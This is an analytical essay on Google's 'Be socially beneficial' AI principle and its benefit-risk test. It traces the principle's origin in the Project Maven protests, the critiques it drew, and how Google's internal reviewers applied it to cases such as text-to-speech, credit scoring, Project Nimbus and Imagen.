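# Google's "Be socially beneficial" AI principle, 2018 to 2026

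## What Google promised in June 2018

On June 7, 2018, Google published the first version of its AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. It listed seven objectives for AI applications and four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. The first objective was "Be socially beneficial." Under that heading, Google said it would go ahead with a technology where it believed that the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. This wording stood until Google rewrote the AI Principles in February 2025.

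### Project Maven and the staff petition

The timing was largely due to a military contract. In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, and that Google expected the contract, which it described as worth $9 million, to grow to $250 million a year. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the work public in March 2018. Employees then petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven. According to Fortune (2018), they also wanted him to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by April and more than 4,000 by June, and about a dozen employees resigned.

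Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff in April that the company was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the Maven contract without them (Meyer, 2018, *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*). On June 1 she announced that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, 2018, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*). Google published its AI Principles six days later.

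Google's own account begins before the protest. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on an "ethical charter" to 2017. A staff biography, Google's *Jen Gennai*, credits Gennai, who later founded the company's Responsible Innovation team, with co-authoring the principles that year. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that Google saw the need for such principles when it first considered the Maven contract. The company made all three statements after the protest had begun, so they deserve some caution. They are still plausible, because the petitioners wanted a ban on one kind of work, while a general test of benefits against risks answers a much wider question. I think the protest probably determined when Google published the principles and sharpened the language on weapons, while work on the rest may well have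 been under way already.

### The benefit-risk test, phrase by phrase

The test is a single sentence in which Google promises to take into account "a broad range of social and economic factors" when it considers developing or using an AI technology, and to proceed where it believes that "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides." The wording leaves much to Google's judgment.

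Google did not list the social and economic factors it would take into account. It listed only six fields in which it expected AI to have large effects: healthcare, security, energy, transportation, manufacturing and entertainment. A reviewer could not tell from the sentence whether lost jobs count as a downside, or whether Google's own revenue counts as an economic benefit. Google could also consider a factor carefully and then give it almost no weight, and it would still have taken that factor into account.

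Because of the words "we believe," the promise depends on Google's opinion. Google keeps its word even if a product it releases does great harm, as long as it sincerely expected the product to do good. Google did not say what evidence the belief must rest on, or that anyone must write down the reasons for it.

The word "overall" implies adding gains and losses together, no matter whom they affect, so a modest gain for millions of users can outweigh a serious loss for a few hundred. Google did not specify whether the total should include one country or the whole world, or how many years it should include.

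The words "likely" and "foreseeable" lean toward caution, because a benefit counts only if it will probably happen, while a risk counts if Google can foresee it, even if it is improbable. For example, a medical tool might have a one-in-five chance of greatly speeding up diagnosis and a one-in-fifty chance of leaking patient records. On a strict reading, Google would count the leak but not the faster diagnosis. But Google also decides how heavily to weigh the leak and how hard to look for such risks, and a team that does little testing will foresee fewer of them.

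"Substantially" means that a project whose benefits barely exceed its risks should not go ahead. Google did not say how wide the margin must be, and it could hardly have given a number, because faster diagnoses, leaked records and lost jobs have no common unit. "Downsides" broadens what counts against a project beyond risks, which may never happen, to include certain drawbacks such as the electricity a model uses. Google gave no examples of downsides, so how much the word adds depends on what reviewers think to include.

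Google also named no outside judge and did not commit to publishing its assessments. Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) cited this sentence as an example of hedging and joked that the company had "discovered utilitarianism," the doctrine that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. Its more serious complaint was about who would decide whether Google had kept its commitments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised the same problem on the day Google published the principles. EFF (2018) argued that without independent and transparent review, the public would have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes." Google did say in an accompanying white paper, quoted in *Google* by the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, that its launch process for every new project, product or significant feature would include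 a check against its principles. ARTICLE 19 could find no account of how Google would carry out the review, which in practice fell to committees of Google's own staff.

Some of this vagueness was hard to avoid, because one sentence had to cover photo search, cancer screening and cloud contracts, and a formula precise enough for one of them would have been useless for the others. But Google had called the AI Principles "concrete standards" that would "actively govern" its research and product development. Its reviewers could use the benefit-risk test to guide their decisions, but the test gave outsiders no way to check those decisions.

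### Information, local norms and free release

The first principle has a second paragraph, which critics mostly passed over. In it Google made three further commitments:

- It would "strive to make high-quality and accurate information readily available using AI."
- While doing so, it would continue to respect the cultural, social and legal norms of the countries where it operates.
- It would continue to "thoughtfully evaluate" when to make its technologies available on a non-commercial basis.

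Google's commitments to provide accurate information and to respect local norms can conflict. If a government forbids accurate reporting on a subject, Google cannot keep both, and it did not say which takes priority. ARTICLE 19 argued, about the AI Principles generally, that Google's commitment to human rights should not vary with where it does business. Google also promised to consider releasing its technology non-commercially, but it could keep that promise and still decide to charge every time.

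### "Where" and "only where"

A second version of the benefit-risk test appears further down, in the first item on the list of excluded applications. Google ruled out technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm," and added a rule, here called the material-harm rule, for cases with a material risk of harm. The two versions are similar but differ in several ways.

| | First principle | Material-harm rule |
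|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any AI technology Google considers developing or using | Technologies with "a material risk of harm" |
| Google will proceed | "where" the test is met | "only where" the test is met |
| Benefits | "overall likely benefits" | "the benefits" |
| Costs | "foreseeable risks and downsides" | "the risks" |
| Added duty | None | "appropriate safety constraints" |
| Who judges | Google | Google |

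Google's first principle describes what the company will do with projects that pass its test, but not what it will do with projects that fail. Taken literally, it forbids nothing, because it lacks the word "only." Similarly, a landlord who says "I will rent to you where you have a steady job" has not said that she turns everyone else away, as she would have by saying "only where." The material-harm rule does include that limit. Where the risk of harm is material, Google may go ahead only if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

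The natural reading of the first principle is the stricter one, that Google would proceed only where likely benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Google put the sentence under the words "AI should," and a test that nothing can fail would be a strange thing to announce. *Google’s new principles on AI need to be better*, a critical article in The Conversation, reported that Google would "only" proceed where the test was met, although the first principle does not contain that word. Google's own 2021 summary shortened the objective to being socially beneficial, "with the likely benefit to people and society substantially exceeding" the risks, which also sounds like a condition. However, Google explicitly committed to hold back only in the material-harm rule, which applies only after Google has judged a risk to be material. Google defined neither "material" nor "harm." A product with slight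 benefits and slight risks might therefore fail the first principle's test without breaking an express promise.

### The other excluded applications, and the factors for judging uses

The material-harm rule made the opening exclusion a matter of weighing. Coldewey (2018), in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, glossed it as "subject to risk/benefit analysis." Google attached no such condition to the remaining three:

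- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

This list was narrower than what the petitioners had asked for. Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google had not explained which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose norms on surveillance it meant. Google noted in a PDF edition of its *AI Principles* that the list "may evolve,"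 and deleted the list in the February 2025 revision. Fortune (2025) reported that the wording on weapons and surveillance had gone.

For technologies with both good and bad uses, Google offered more guidance in its seventh principle, "Be made available for uses that accord with these principles." It promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" and to judge likely uses by four factors:

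- the primary purpose and likely use of the technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use;
- whether the technology is unique to Google or generally available;
- whether its use will have a significant impact;
- whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building a custom solution.

These factors are closer to usable criteria than anything in the first principle. A reviewer could use them to distinguish a translation service open to everyone from a targeting system built for one army. But Google did not rank them or say what result should follow from them. The promise to "work to limit" misuse was also softer than the company's earlier guidelines, according to CNBC reporting that Kelleher cites. Google said this was because it cannot control every use of its technology.

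### The human-rights objection

In June 2018, the article in The Conversation made a deeper criticism of the kind of test Google had chosen, arguing that balancing risks against benefits "is not compatible with human rights." Human rights belong to each person separately, so other people's gains do not cancel a violation. A test that adds up effects across everyone will still approve a project that violates somebody's rights if the benefits are large enough.

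Suppose a government wants a system to detect welfare fraud. The system would save a great deal of public money but wrongly cut off several hundred families, most of them from one minority. It might easily pass a test that compares total benefits with total harms. Under the standard proposed in The Conversation, Google could not build it until it found a way to prevent the harm to those families. Requiring a wider margin of benefit would not solve the problem, because Google could still trade away the families' rights if the benefit were large enough. The article called instead for human rights impact assessments, independent oversight, and a way for injured people to bring claims. ARTICLE 19 made a milder complaint about the material-harm rule, which was that Google had not explained how it would weigh benefits against harms when something helps one group and harms another.

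The objection is too broad as stated, because human-rights law permits some weighing. States may restrict privacy or free expression when the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and EFF wanted Google to follow the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a surveillance standard built on that idea. But proportionality is much stricter than comparing total benefits with total harms. A measure fails if a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim, however large its benefits. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no weighing at all.

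Defenders of Google can fairly answer the rest of the objection by pointing out that the benefit-risk test never stood alone. In addition to its objectives, Google listed applications it would not design or deploy. Apart from the material-harm rule, these exclusions applied regardless of benefit, and Google would weigh benefits against risks only for applications they left open. Human-rights advocates saw value in this. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the exclusion on international law and human rights as a "clear and bold commitment."

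That answer covers a system whose purpose is to violate rights, but not the welfare-fraud system, whose purpose is lawful. Google's exclusion was based on a system's purpose, while the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as The Conversation pointed out, also cover the effects of what companies do. Google therefore left harmful side effects to the benefit-risk test and to softer objectives, such as its aim to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people." Side effects are probably the larger part of the problem for a company that mostly sells general-purpose products. Even the limit on purpose depended on what "widely accepted" meant. EFF noted that governments had not settled how many human-rights principles apply to AI, and Common Dreams' *Why Project Maven Is the Litmus Test For Google's New Principles* (2018), an op-ed written on behalf of Amnesty International, asked who would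 decide.

The same op-ed argued that Google should cancel Maven, its existing drone work, at once if the project broke the new principles, and that if Maven complied, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes." Google did not cancel the contract, and Greene wrote that the company would honor it in a way consistent with the AI Principles. Yet a Google representative told the technology site The Verge that the company would probably not have taken the job had the principles existed earlier. According to The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, the guidelines hypothetically permitted the work because Google classed it as non-offensive, but the representative considered it too close for comfort. The weapons exclusion thus left the case that prompted it to Google's own judgment.

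## How reviewers applied the test, 2018 to 2021

Google wrote in a six-month update that committees of its own staff had carried out more than 100 AI Principles reviews by December 2018. Most projects passed. Google modified some and held back "a small number," but did not say how many fell into each group. Google reported in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) and *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) that reviewers then went through hundreds of projects a year.

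### Who did the reviewing

Google described three tiers of review in its 2021 report. Product teams were responsible for spotting problems in their own work, with help from specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second tier was the Responsible Innovation team, the central group that ran AI Principles reviews, which drew on social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. Some divisions also had their own committees at this level, including two at Google Cloud and one for health projects that Google added in 2020. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior executives from product, research and business, which took the hardest cases and those that would set precedents.

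### From intake to decision

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, and the 2020 report together give the following procedure:

1. Intake: any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Reviewers also searched upcoming research and customer deals for risky projects. They then picked out the AI Principles that seemed relevant.
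2. Analysis: reviewers considered the scale and scope of the potential benefits and harms, and consulted Google's experts in fields such as security and machine-learning fairness.
3. Precedent: they looked for earlier decisions on similar technology, much as judges use case law. The central team kept a library of past cases for this purpose.
4. Adjustment: reviewers could ask for technical tests, bring in outside experts and propose changes. Once leaders signed off on the changes, the product team added them to its development plan.
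5. Decision: reviewers decided whether Google should pursue the project.
6. Escalation: if a difficult question affected several products, the ATRC decided instead. It could order major changes or stop the project, and its ruling could become a precedent.

In the white paper that accompanied the AI Principles, Google promised to check every new project, product or significant feature against them. But the formal review covered only projects that someone referred or that reviewers picked out. A product team that saw no problem in its own work might never have asked for a review.

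It is also unclear whether reviewers applied the benefit-risk test to every project they reviewed. In 2019 Google wrote that it assessed each project against all the principles, but by 2020 it said reviewers applied the "relevant" ones. Under the later description, reviewers could have decided a case on privacy or bias alone.

When reviewers did weigh benefits and risks, they assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of both best-case and worst-case scenarios, according to the December 2018 update. They could therefore count improbable benefits as well as improbable harms. A strict reading of the test is less even-handed because it leaves out improbable benefits.

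Google did not turn any of this into a score. Tracy Frey, a director at Google Cloud, had tried to write an ethics checklist and concluded that it was impossible, because the right answer depends on the technology, the data and the use together. In *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), she wrote that alignment with the principles is "often unquantifiable, subjective, culturally relative." If so, "substantially" never had a fixed meaning, and reviewers had to rely on precedent for consistency.

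### Text-to-speech

Google's decision about text-to-speech software, which reads written words aloud in a synthetic voice, is the best example of the benefit-risk test in use, because Google named the first principle in its explanation.

A research paper described a speech system that Google's researchers could train once on a large body of recordings and then adapt to new tasks with much less data. Google thought the system could help people with voice disabilities, but that someone could also use it to imitate a particular person's voice to deceive others or get past voice-activated security. Reviewers asked whether publishing the paper might cause overall harm or unfair bias. They approved publication because the system needed better recordings than an impostor could take from the internet, and because listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Google decided not to open-source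 the models.

Several other text-to-speech projects reached the executive council, which set a policy for the whole company. Google explained its reasoning in July 2020. Senior technical and business leads considered whether the technology was socially beneficial, accountable to people and private by design, and whether it was likely to cause overall harm. They identified two benefits, a better user interface in various products and easier access for people with hearing impairments. The second is puzzling, since synthetic speech mostly helps people who cannot see or speak. They weighed these benefits against the risks of voice mimicry and impersonation, media manipulation and defamation.

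The reviewers recommended using text-to-speech in Google's products, but only with the user's consent and with privacy and security measures on the device to guard against misuse. They did not approve open-sourcing the models, because someone might use them to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people.

Reviewers therefore gave three different answers for the same technology. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a slide presentation for a Japanese ministry, lists them: the research was publishable with cautionary language, products were acceptable with consent, and open release risked malicious use. The main difference was how much control Google would keep. It could add safeguards to its own products, but it could not recall an openly released model once others had copied it. Reviewers seem to have used the test mainly to find conditions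 under which the technology would pass, rather than to approve or reject it outright.

Google's explanation gave no estimate of how large the benefits or risks were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the margin was "substantial." It also didn't mention any benefit of open release, such as letting other developers build speech tools for disabled people, although a fair comparison would have included one. It is also unclear how much the first principle mattered. In 2019 Google had justified its refusal to open-source by "the risk of overall harm," which echoes the list of excluded applications and might have been reason enough by itself.

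Reviewers reached a similar compromise in 2020 on research into deepfake detectors. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, had found five ways to attack a leading detector. Publishing them could help forgers, but it could also help others build better detectors. Reviewers approved the paper but withheld the model. In 2021, Google reported a decision not to release models that generate realistic faces, and wrote that reviewers weigh whether a social benefit "substantially exceeds potential challenges." This is close to the first principle's wording, although "challenges" is milder than "risks and downsides."

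### Decisions on other grounds

In the other known cases, Google either cited a different principle or did not name one. In 2018 Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let customers build face recognition into their own software. The ATRC agreed to hold it back until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions," and advised the team to focus on narrow uses. Google did not tie the decision to a principle in its December 2018 update. In July 2020 it presented the decision as an example of its refusal to build AI that violates human rights or enables surveillance that violates international norms, so those exclusions probably mattered more than the benefit-risk test.

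As Google recounted in *Respecting rights*, it announced one narrow use, Celebrity Recognition, in October 2019. The tool helps media companies find famous people in their footage. Along with the announcement, Google released a summary of a human-rights assessment it had commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit consultancy. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) warned that nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, that children could end up in the database, and that some celebrities might not have given meaningful consent. It also raised concerns about footage from sources such as closed-circuit television.

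BSR recommended a narrow definition of celebrity, a way for celebrities to opt out, a limit on the types of footage, and a vetting process for customers. Google adopted these recommendations and did not let customers add faces of their own. BSR thought the measures gave Google a firm basis for reducing the risks, but it did not examine data on the tool's performance, and it noted that Google had little insight into how customers would use the tool. Google paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control.

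BSR based its work on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It looked for harms to particular groups and ways to prevent those harms, as the critics in The Conversation had wanted, rather than comparing total benefits with total harms. Google also considered the tool's usefulness, and the main benefit it described was that media companies could search and index their libraries. So Google apparently counted convenience for paying customers as a benefit, a point the first principle had left open.

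By December 2018 reviewers had also changed a project on visual speech recognition, or automated lip reading. They wanted it to explain clearly how the technology could assist people and which of the model's limitations would reduce misuse. Google did not name a principle here, but the benefit-risk test compares benefits and risks like these. Judging by Google's brief description, the change may have affected only how the researchers presented their work.

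Google's rejection of a credit-scoring project is the clearest case of a decision based on a different principle. In September 2020 Google Cloud considered a financial firm's request for AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Reuters reported in September 2021 that the cloud unit expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. A committee known as Lemonaid nevertheless voted unanimously against the project in October 2020, because a system that learned from past data might repeat past discrimination. The committee, which had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, also decided to skip all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

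Google explained the credit decisions by citing the principle against unfair bias, not the first principle. It also wrote that AI might one day widen access to credit, which would be a social benefit, but it did not report that anyone weighed this benefit against the discrimination. The risk of bias was apparently enough to stop the work, at least until Google could reduce it.

Google Cloud's Lemonaid committee was probably the same as Google's Deal Review Committee. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, reported that Lemonaid screened custom systems for individual customers, which was the Deal Review Committee's job. Iced Tea, Cloud's other committee, examined general building blocks that many customers could use, so it corresponds to Google's Product Review Committee. Reuters described Lemonaid as a group of about 20 managers, social scientists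 and engineers, but Google wrote in 2021 that its Deal Review Committee had four senior executives, all of whom had to agree. Neither Google nor the reporters explained the difference in size. Perhaps four executives voted and the others advised them, or Google changed the membership after the October 2020 vote.

Both Cloud committees also dealt with software that reads emotions. One customer wanted to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, but Kahn reported that Google declined because of possible racial or ethnic bias. The ATRC held back new emotion-reading services in 2020, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. In 2021, according to Reuters, Iced Tea began reviewing a service from 2015 that sorted faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The committee blocked 13 other emotions that Google had planned to add,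 including embarrassment and contentment. Reuters did not name the principle involved, but the concern about cultural differences fits the principle on unfair bias better than the benefit-risk test.

### The independence objection

These cases show that reviewers could turn down profitable work. But nearly all of them come from Google's own publications or from interviews with its staff, so they may not be typical. Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with such broad consequences on their own. They argued that an internal ethics committee cannot be truly independent, and that competitive pressure limits what it will disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that a truly transparent and independent committee might be the best solution, but considered this unrealistic and favored external oversight.

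Google, Microsoft and IBM, the three companies in the Reuters story, replied that they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible enough to keep up with new technology, and that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. Frey had argued in 2020 that publishing every decision was unnecessary and would break Google's privacy commitments. She wrote that no decision would please everyone, but that people could still trust Google if they understood how it made its decisions.

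Frey's argument is reasonable for confidential customer deals, but it does not explain why Google could not publish the number of projects it refused, or more cases with the customers' names removed, as it did for credit scoring. The appeal to financial interest is weaker, because the objection concerns cases in which the responsible choice costs money. The credit-scoring refusal shows that a committee could make that choice, but outsiders do not know how often committees made the opposite choice.

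On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced an eight-member external council that would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings in 2019 and a public report on the discussions.

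James's appointment caused an outcry over her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reported that one member quit within days. Google ended the council on April 4, before its members had met, according to The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019). Walker wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

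Even if the council had survived, it would probably not have answered the independence objection. Google had given it an advisory role, and Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness told MIT Technology Review that such a group needs the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that change so quickly. The philosopher Evan Selinger saw a problem in the AI Principles themselves. People in academia, civil society and technology companies had told him that the principles were flexible enough that Google would not have to compromise its long-term growth. Google later consulted outsiders in other ways, including BSR's assessment and a quarterly roundtable with community groups that began in 2020, but its own executives still made the decisions.

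### Project Nimbus

Outsiders know more about one decision that Google did not choose to publicize. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's government and military. Google announced its part in May 2021. Reporters later saw internal documents about the deal and described them in The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (December 2024) and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

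The New York Times reported that Google's staff, in the documents, expected $1.26 billion in revenue over seven years. The largest share, an estimated $525 million, would come from Israel's Ministry of Defense. The Intercept reported a higher forecast of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 for an Israeli data center that would also serve banks and other companies.

Four months before the announcement, lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that customers could use Google's services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and that this could damage Google's reputation. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services, and the contract would prevent it from restricting what kinds of services and information the government moved to the cloud.

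BSR, which had assessed Celebrity Recognition, advised Google to withhold AI and machine-learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. It also recommended checks on how customers used the services, and a contract that included the AI Principles. According to The New York Times, Google had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel, and the Israeli government did not add the AI Principles to the contract. Google did obtain the right to suspend customers that broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy, but The Intercept reported that a confidential, amended policy governs the use of Nimbus, and that a lawyer for Israel's Finance Ministry had said Google could not terminate service.

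Google told The New York Times that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing government contracts, including compliance with its AI Principles. It said Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms, and that the deal is not meant for secret or highly sensitive work, or for military work related to weapons or intelligence. When The Intercept asked what Google could see of Israel's use and what control it had, the company repeated an earlier statement instead of answering.

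Neither outlet reported that Google's staff had weighed benefits to the public against the danger to Palestinians, and the gains they described were revenue for Google. Google could have applied the benefit-risk test elsewhere, since reporters may not have seen every document and Israel's Finance Ministry said that Nimbus would improve Israelis' daily lives. But Google had foreseen a serious harm and knew that it would struggle to detect that harm. According to the internal report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally accept these risks before Google submitted its bid. Kurian was also responsible for winning the cloud unit's business, which is the conflict of interest that concerned critics of internal review.

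As with Nimbus, Google knew it would see little of what customers did with Celebrity Recognition, so it vetted them and narrowed the product. For Nimbus, it accepted a contract that limited its ability to do either.

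## Generative AI and the test, 2022 to January 2024

In 2021 the ATRC considered large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to write new text. Google reported that year that the council had decided research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. The review did not have to be favorable, so executives could still approve a model that reviewers had advised against. According to people familiar with the matter, they did so with the chatbot Bard in 2023.

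### How Google calculated risk

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* described an updated method for the company's central reviewers. They treated risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They started from "inherent risk," the risk before any safeguards, and looked for safeguards to reduce it.

Reviewers also considered the harm that would persist if Google didn't launch the technology. Google's example was AI that helps specialists diagnose disease. Such a tool might raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but reviewers had to weigh them against its value to patients.

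Counting the harm of not launching a product can change whether it passes the test. Suppose reviewers value a product's benefit at 100 points, and it has a 5 percent chance of causing a single harm worth 1,000 points. The expected harm is 50 points, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 2 to 1. If "substantially" means at least 3 to 1, the product fails. If reviewers then add 60 points to the benefit for the harm of not launching, the ratio rises to 3.2 to 1 and the product passes.

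| Invented case | Points in favor | Expected harm | Ratio | Passes at 3 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product as proposed | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 | No |
| With the harm of not launching | 160 | 50 | 3.2 to 1 | Yes |
| With a safeguard that halves the likelihood of harm | 100 | 25 | 4 to 1 | Yes |

The extra 60 points could easily count the same benefit twice. If the product is a diagnostic tool, the original 100 points probably include the patients whose disease it would catch, and those are the same patients who would go undiagnosed if it didn't launch. The addition is justified only if it covers something the first figure left out. For example, reviewers might have measured the benefit against today's level of care when that care was about to get worse.

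Google did not explain how reviewers avoided double counting, and it described the method inconsistently. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, another Google account from 2022, includes the harm of not having a product in the risk rating itself, alongside the harm if the product fails.

A safeguard can change the result without this problem, as the last row of the table shows. But the calculation depends on good estimates, and Google acknowledged that it could not identify every harm in advance. Reviewers of a new kind of chatbot would have had little basis for choosing an estimate of 5 percent rather than 1 or 20 percent.

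One aim of the new method was to develop "clearer standards of acceptable risk," but Google published no threshold or completed calculation. Google also described the first principle loosely, as a way to think through "how the overall benefits of AI exceed risks." The test is whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks.

### LaMDA

Google's main conversational model in 2022 was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Google let some people outside the company try it through AI Test Kitchen, a website for experimental applications. Google reported that LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews, and that the company was proceeding carefully because of concerns about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in software.

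The ATRC completed two reviews of LaMDA that year and decided to put testing and safeguards ahead of releasing the technology quickly. Google said the council, its top level of review, weighed ethical risks against "potential business opportunities" while giving priority to social benefit.

Google also cited the number of reviews in its defense when it fired Blake Lemoine, a researcher who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient. It told reporters that the model had been through eleven reviews, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. That figure is evidence of effort, but Google did not publish the individual reviews' conclusions or say how many of the reviews compared benefits with risks.

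### Imagen and Parti

Google gave a much fuller account of Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from text. It published research on both in 2022 but released neither to the public.

In the Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's researchers wrote that text-to-image models could extend human creativity and lead to new tools for creative work, but that people could also use them for harassment and misinformation. Another problem was that the training data included LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs.

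The researchers' preliminary checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. Raters who compared Imagen's pictures with real ones judged Imagen's more realistic about 39 percent of the time, and about 44 percent once the researchers removed pictures of people. The team released neither the code nor a public demo. The Parti team likewise wrote in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) that it could not release its model directly to the public.

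Google's reviewers worried about deepfakes, violence and pornography, and the company at first blocked even its own testers from generating images of people. Testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 images of human faces and tested whether existing software could detect and block the photorealistic ones. The software worked well, so Google began to allow images of people as long as no face looked photorealistic. This reduced the risk of deepfakes but did little about stereotypes, one of the reasons Google gave for not releasing Imagen without further safeguards.

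In its 2022 report, Google repeated much of the paper's discussion of harms but left out the passage on creativity. The official account of the review therefore contains almost nothing about benefits, apart from the testers' disappointment. It explains well why Google was worried, but not how Google compared the harms with the benefits.

A year later, Google reached a different decision. According to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*, staff discussing photorealistic images of people weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the social benefits of helping small businesses and creators make high-quality content. They agreed to try to make the technology available, with strict testing, filters and other safeguards.

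Google did not explain what had changed. Better safeguards may have lowered the risk, and Google had begun offering some customers SynthID, a digital watermark for Imagen's pictures. But Google now also counted help for small businesses, a benefit it had not mentioned in its 2022 account.

Competition may also have mattered. If similar tools are already available, Google's release adds less harm, because forgers can use another company's model. Under the seventh principle, reviewers were supposed to consider this. But small businesses can use those other models too, so a fair comparison would reduce both the harm and the benefit attributed to Google's release.

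### Dubbing and image descriptions

Google gave better evidence of a benefit for Universal Dubbing, a service that uses AI to dub videos and match the speaker's lips to the new words. Research with partners at the University of Arizona found that realistic dubbed videos helped non-native English speakers learn a language faster. The risk was that someone could use the service to make convincing deepfakes. Reviewers approved the project for research and education, and Google limited access to authorized partners.

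Google presented this case under the first principle, and it is the clearest use of the benefit-risk test in either report. Researchers had tested the benefit, and reviewers limited the service to the uses that produced that benefit. But Google did not report how much faster students learned or how likely it thought misuse was.

The team behind Lookout, an app that describes images for people who are blind or have low vision, faced a conflict between the first principle and the principle against unfair bias. Including a person's gender in a description can help the user, but the app may guess wrong and harm the person in the picture. The team decided to leave gender out of captions and have the model offer a best guess only if the user asked. Blind and non-binary users who tested this approach found it useful and respectful.

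ARTICLE 19 had complained that Google never explained how it would weigh a benefit to one group against a harm to another. The Lookout team found a design that both groups could accept, which is probably better than adding up their gains and losses, but it did not set a general rule for weighing them.

### Surveillance and Dynamic World

In 2022 Google also piloted a framework for deciding whether a project fell under its exclusion of surveillance that violates international norms. Google described three steps:

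1. Review the end use, including whether the surveillance is targeted, mass or indiscriminate, and whether it takes place at home, at work or in public.
2. Review the user, who may be a government, a company or an individual, and any conflict between rights such as security and privacy.
3. Choose safeguards, such as contract terms that require face blurring, training for the people who operate the system, and later checks on how they use it.

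After working with BSR, Google concluded that any acceptable surveillance must at least be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate. This is close to the standard EFF wanted in 2018 and stricter than the benefit-risk test.

Google reported using the framework on Dynamic World, a dataset that uses satellite images and machine learning to track land cover in near real time. It called the framework "pivotal" in explaining how the project's social benefit outweighed the potential for harm. According to Google, the product team and reviewers designed several safeguards and consulted BSR and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. Google then released the dataset and the model openly.

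This is an odd way to apply the exclusion, which made no exception for surveillance with large benefits. Google should have decided whether Dynamic World respected international norms before weighing its benefits. It may have done so, since it wrote that the framework was for uses within those norms, but it did not report whether Dynamic World was necessary or proportionate.

Dynamic World was also an easy case, because it was designed to measure land rather than watch people. A government customer with sensitive uses would have been a better test. For such customers, the framework suggested contractual restrictions and checks on later use, but Google had already accepted a Nimbus contract that made both difficult.

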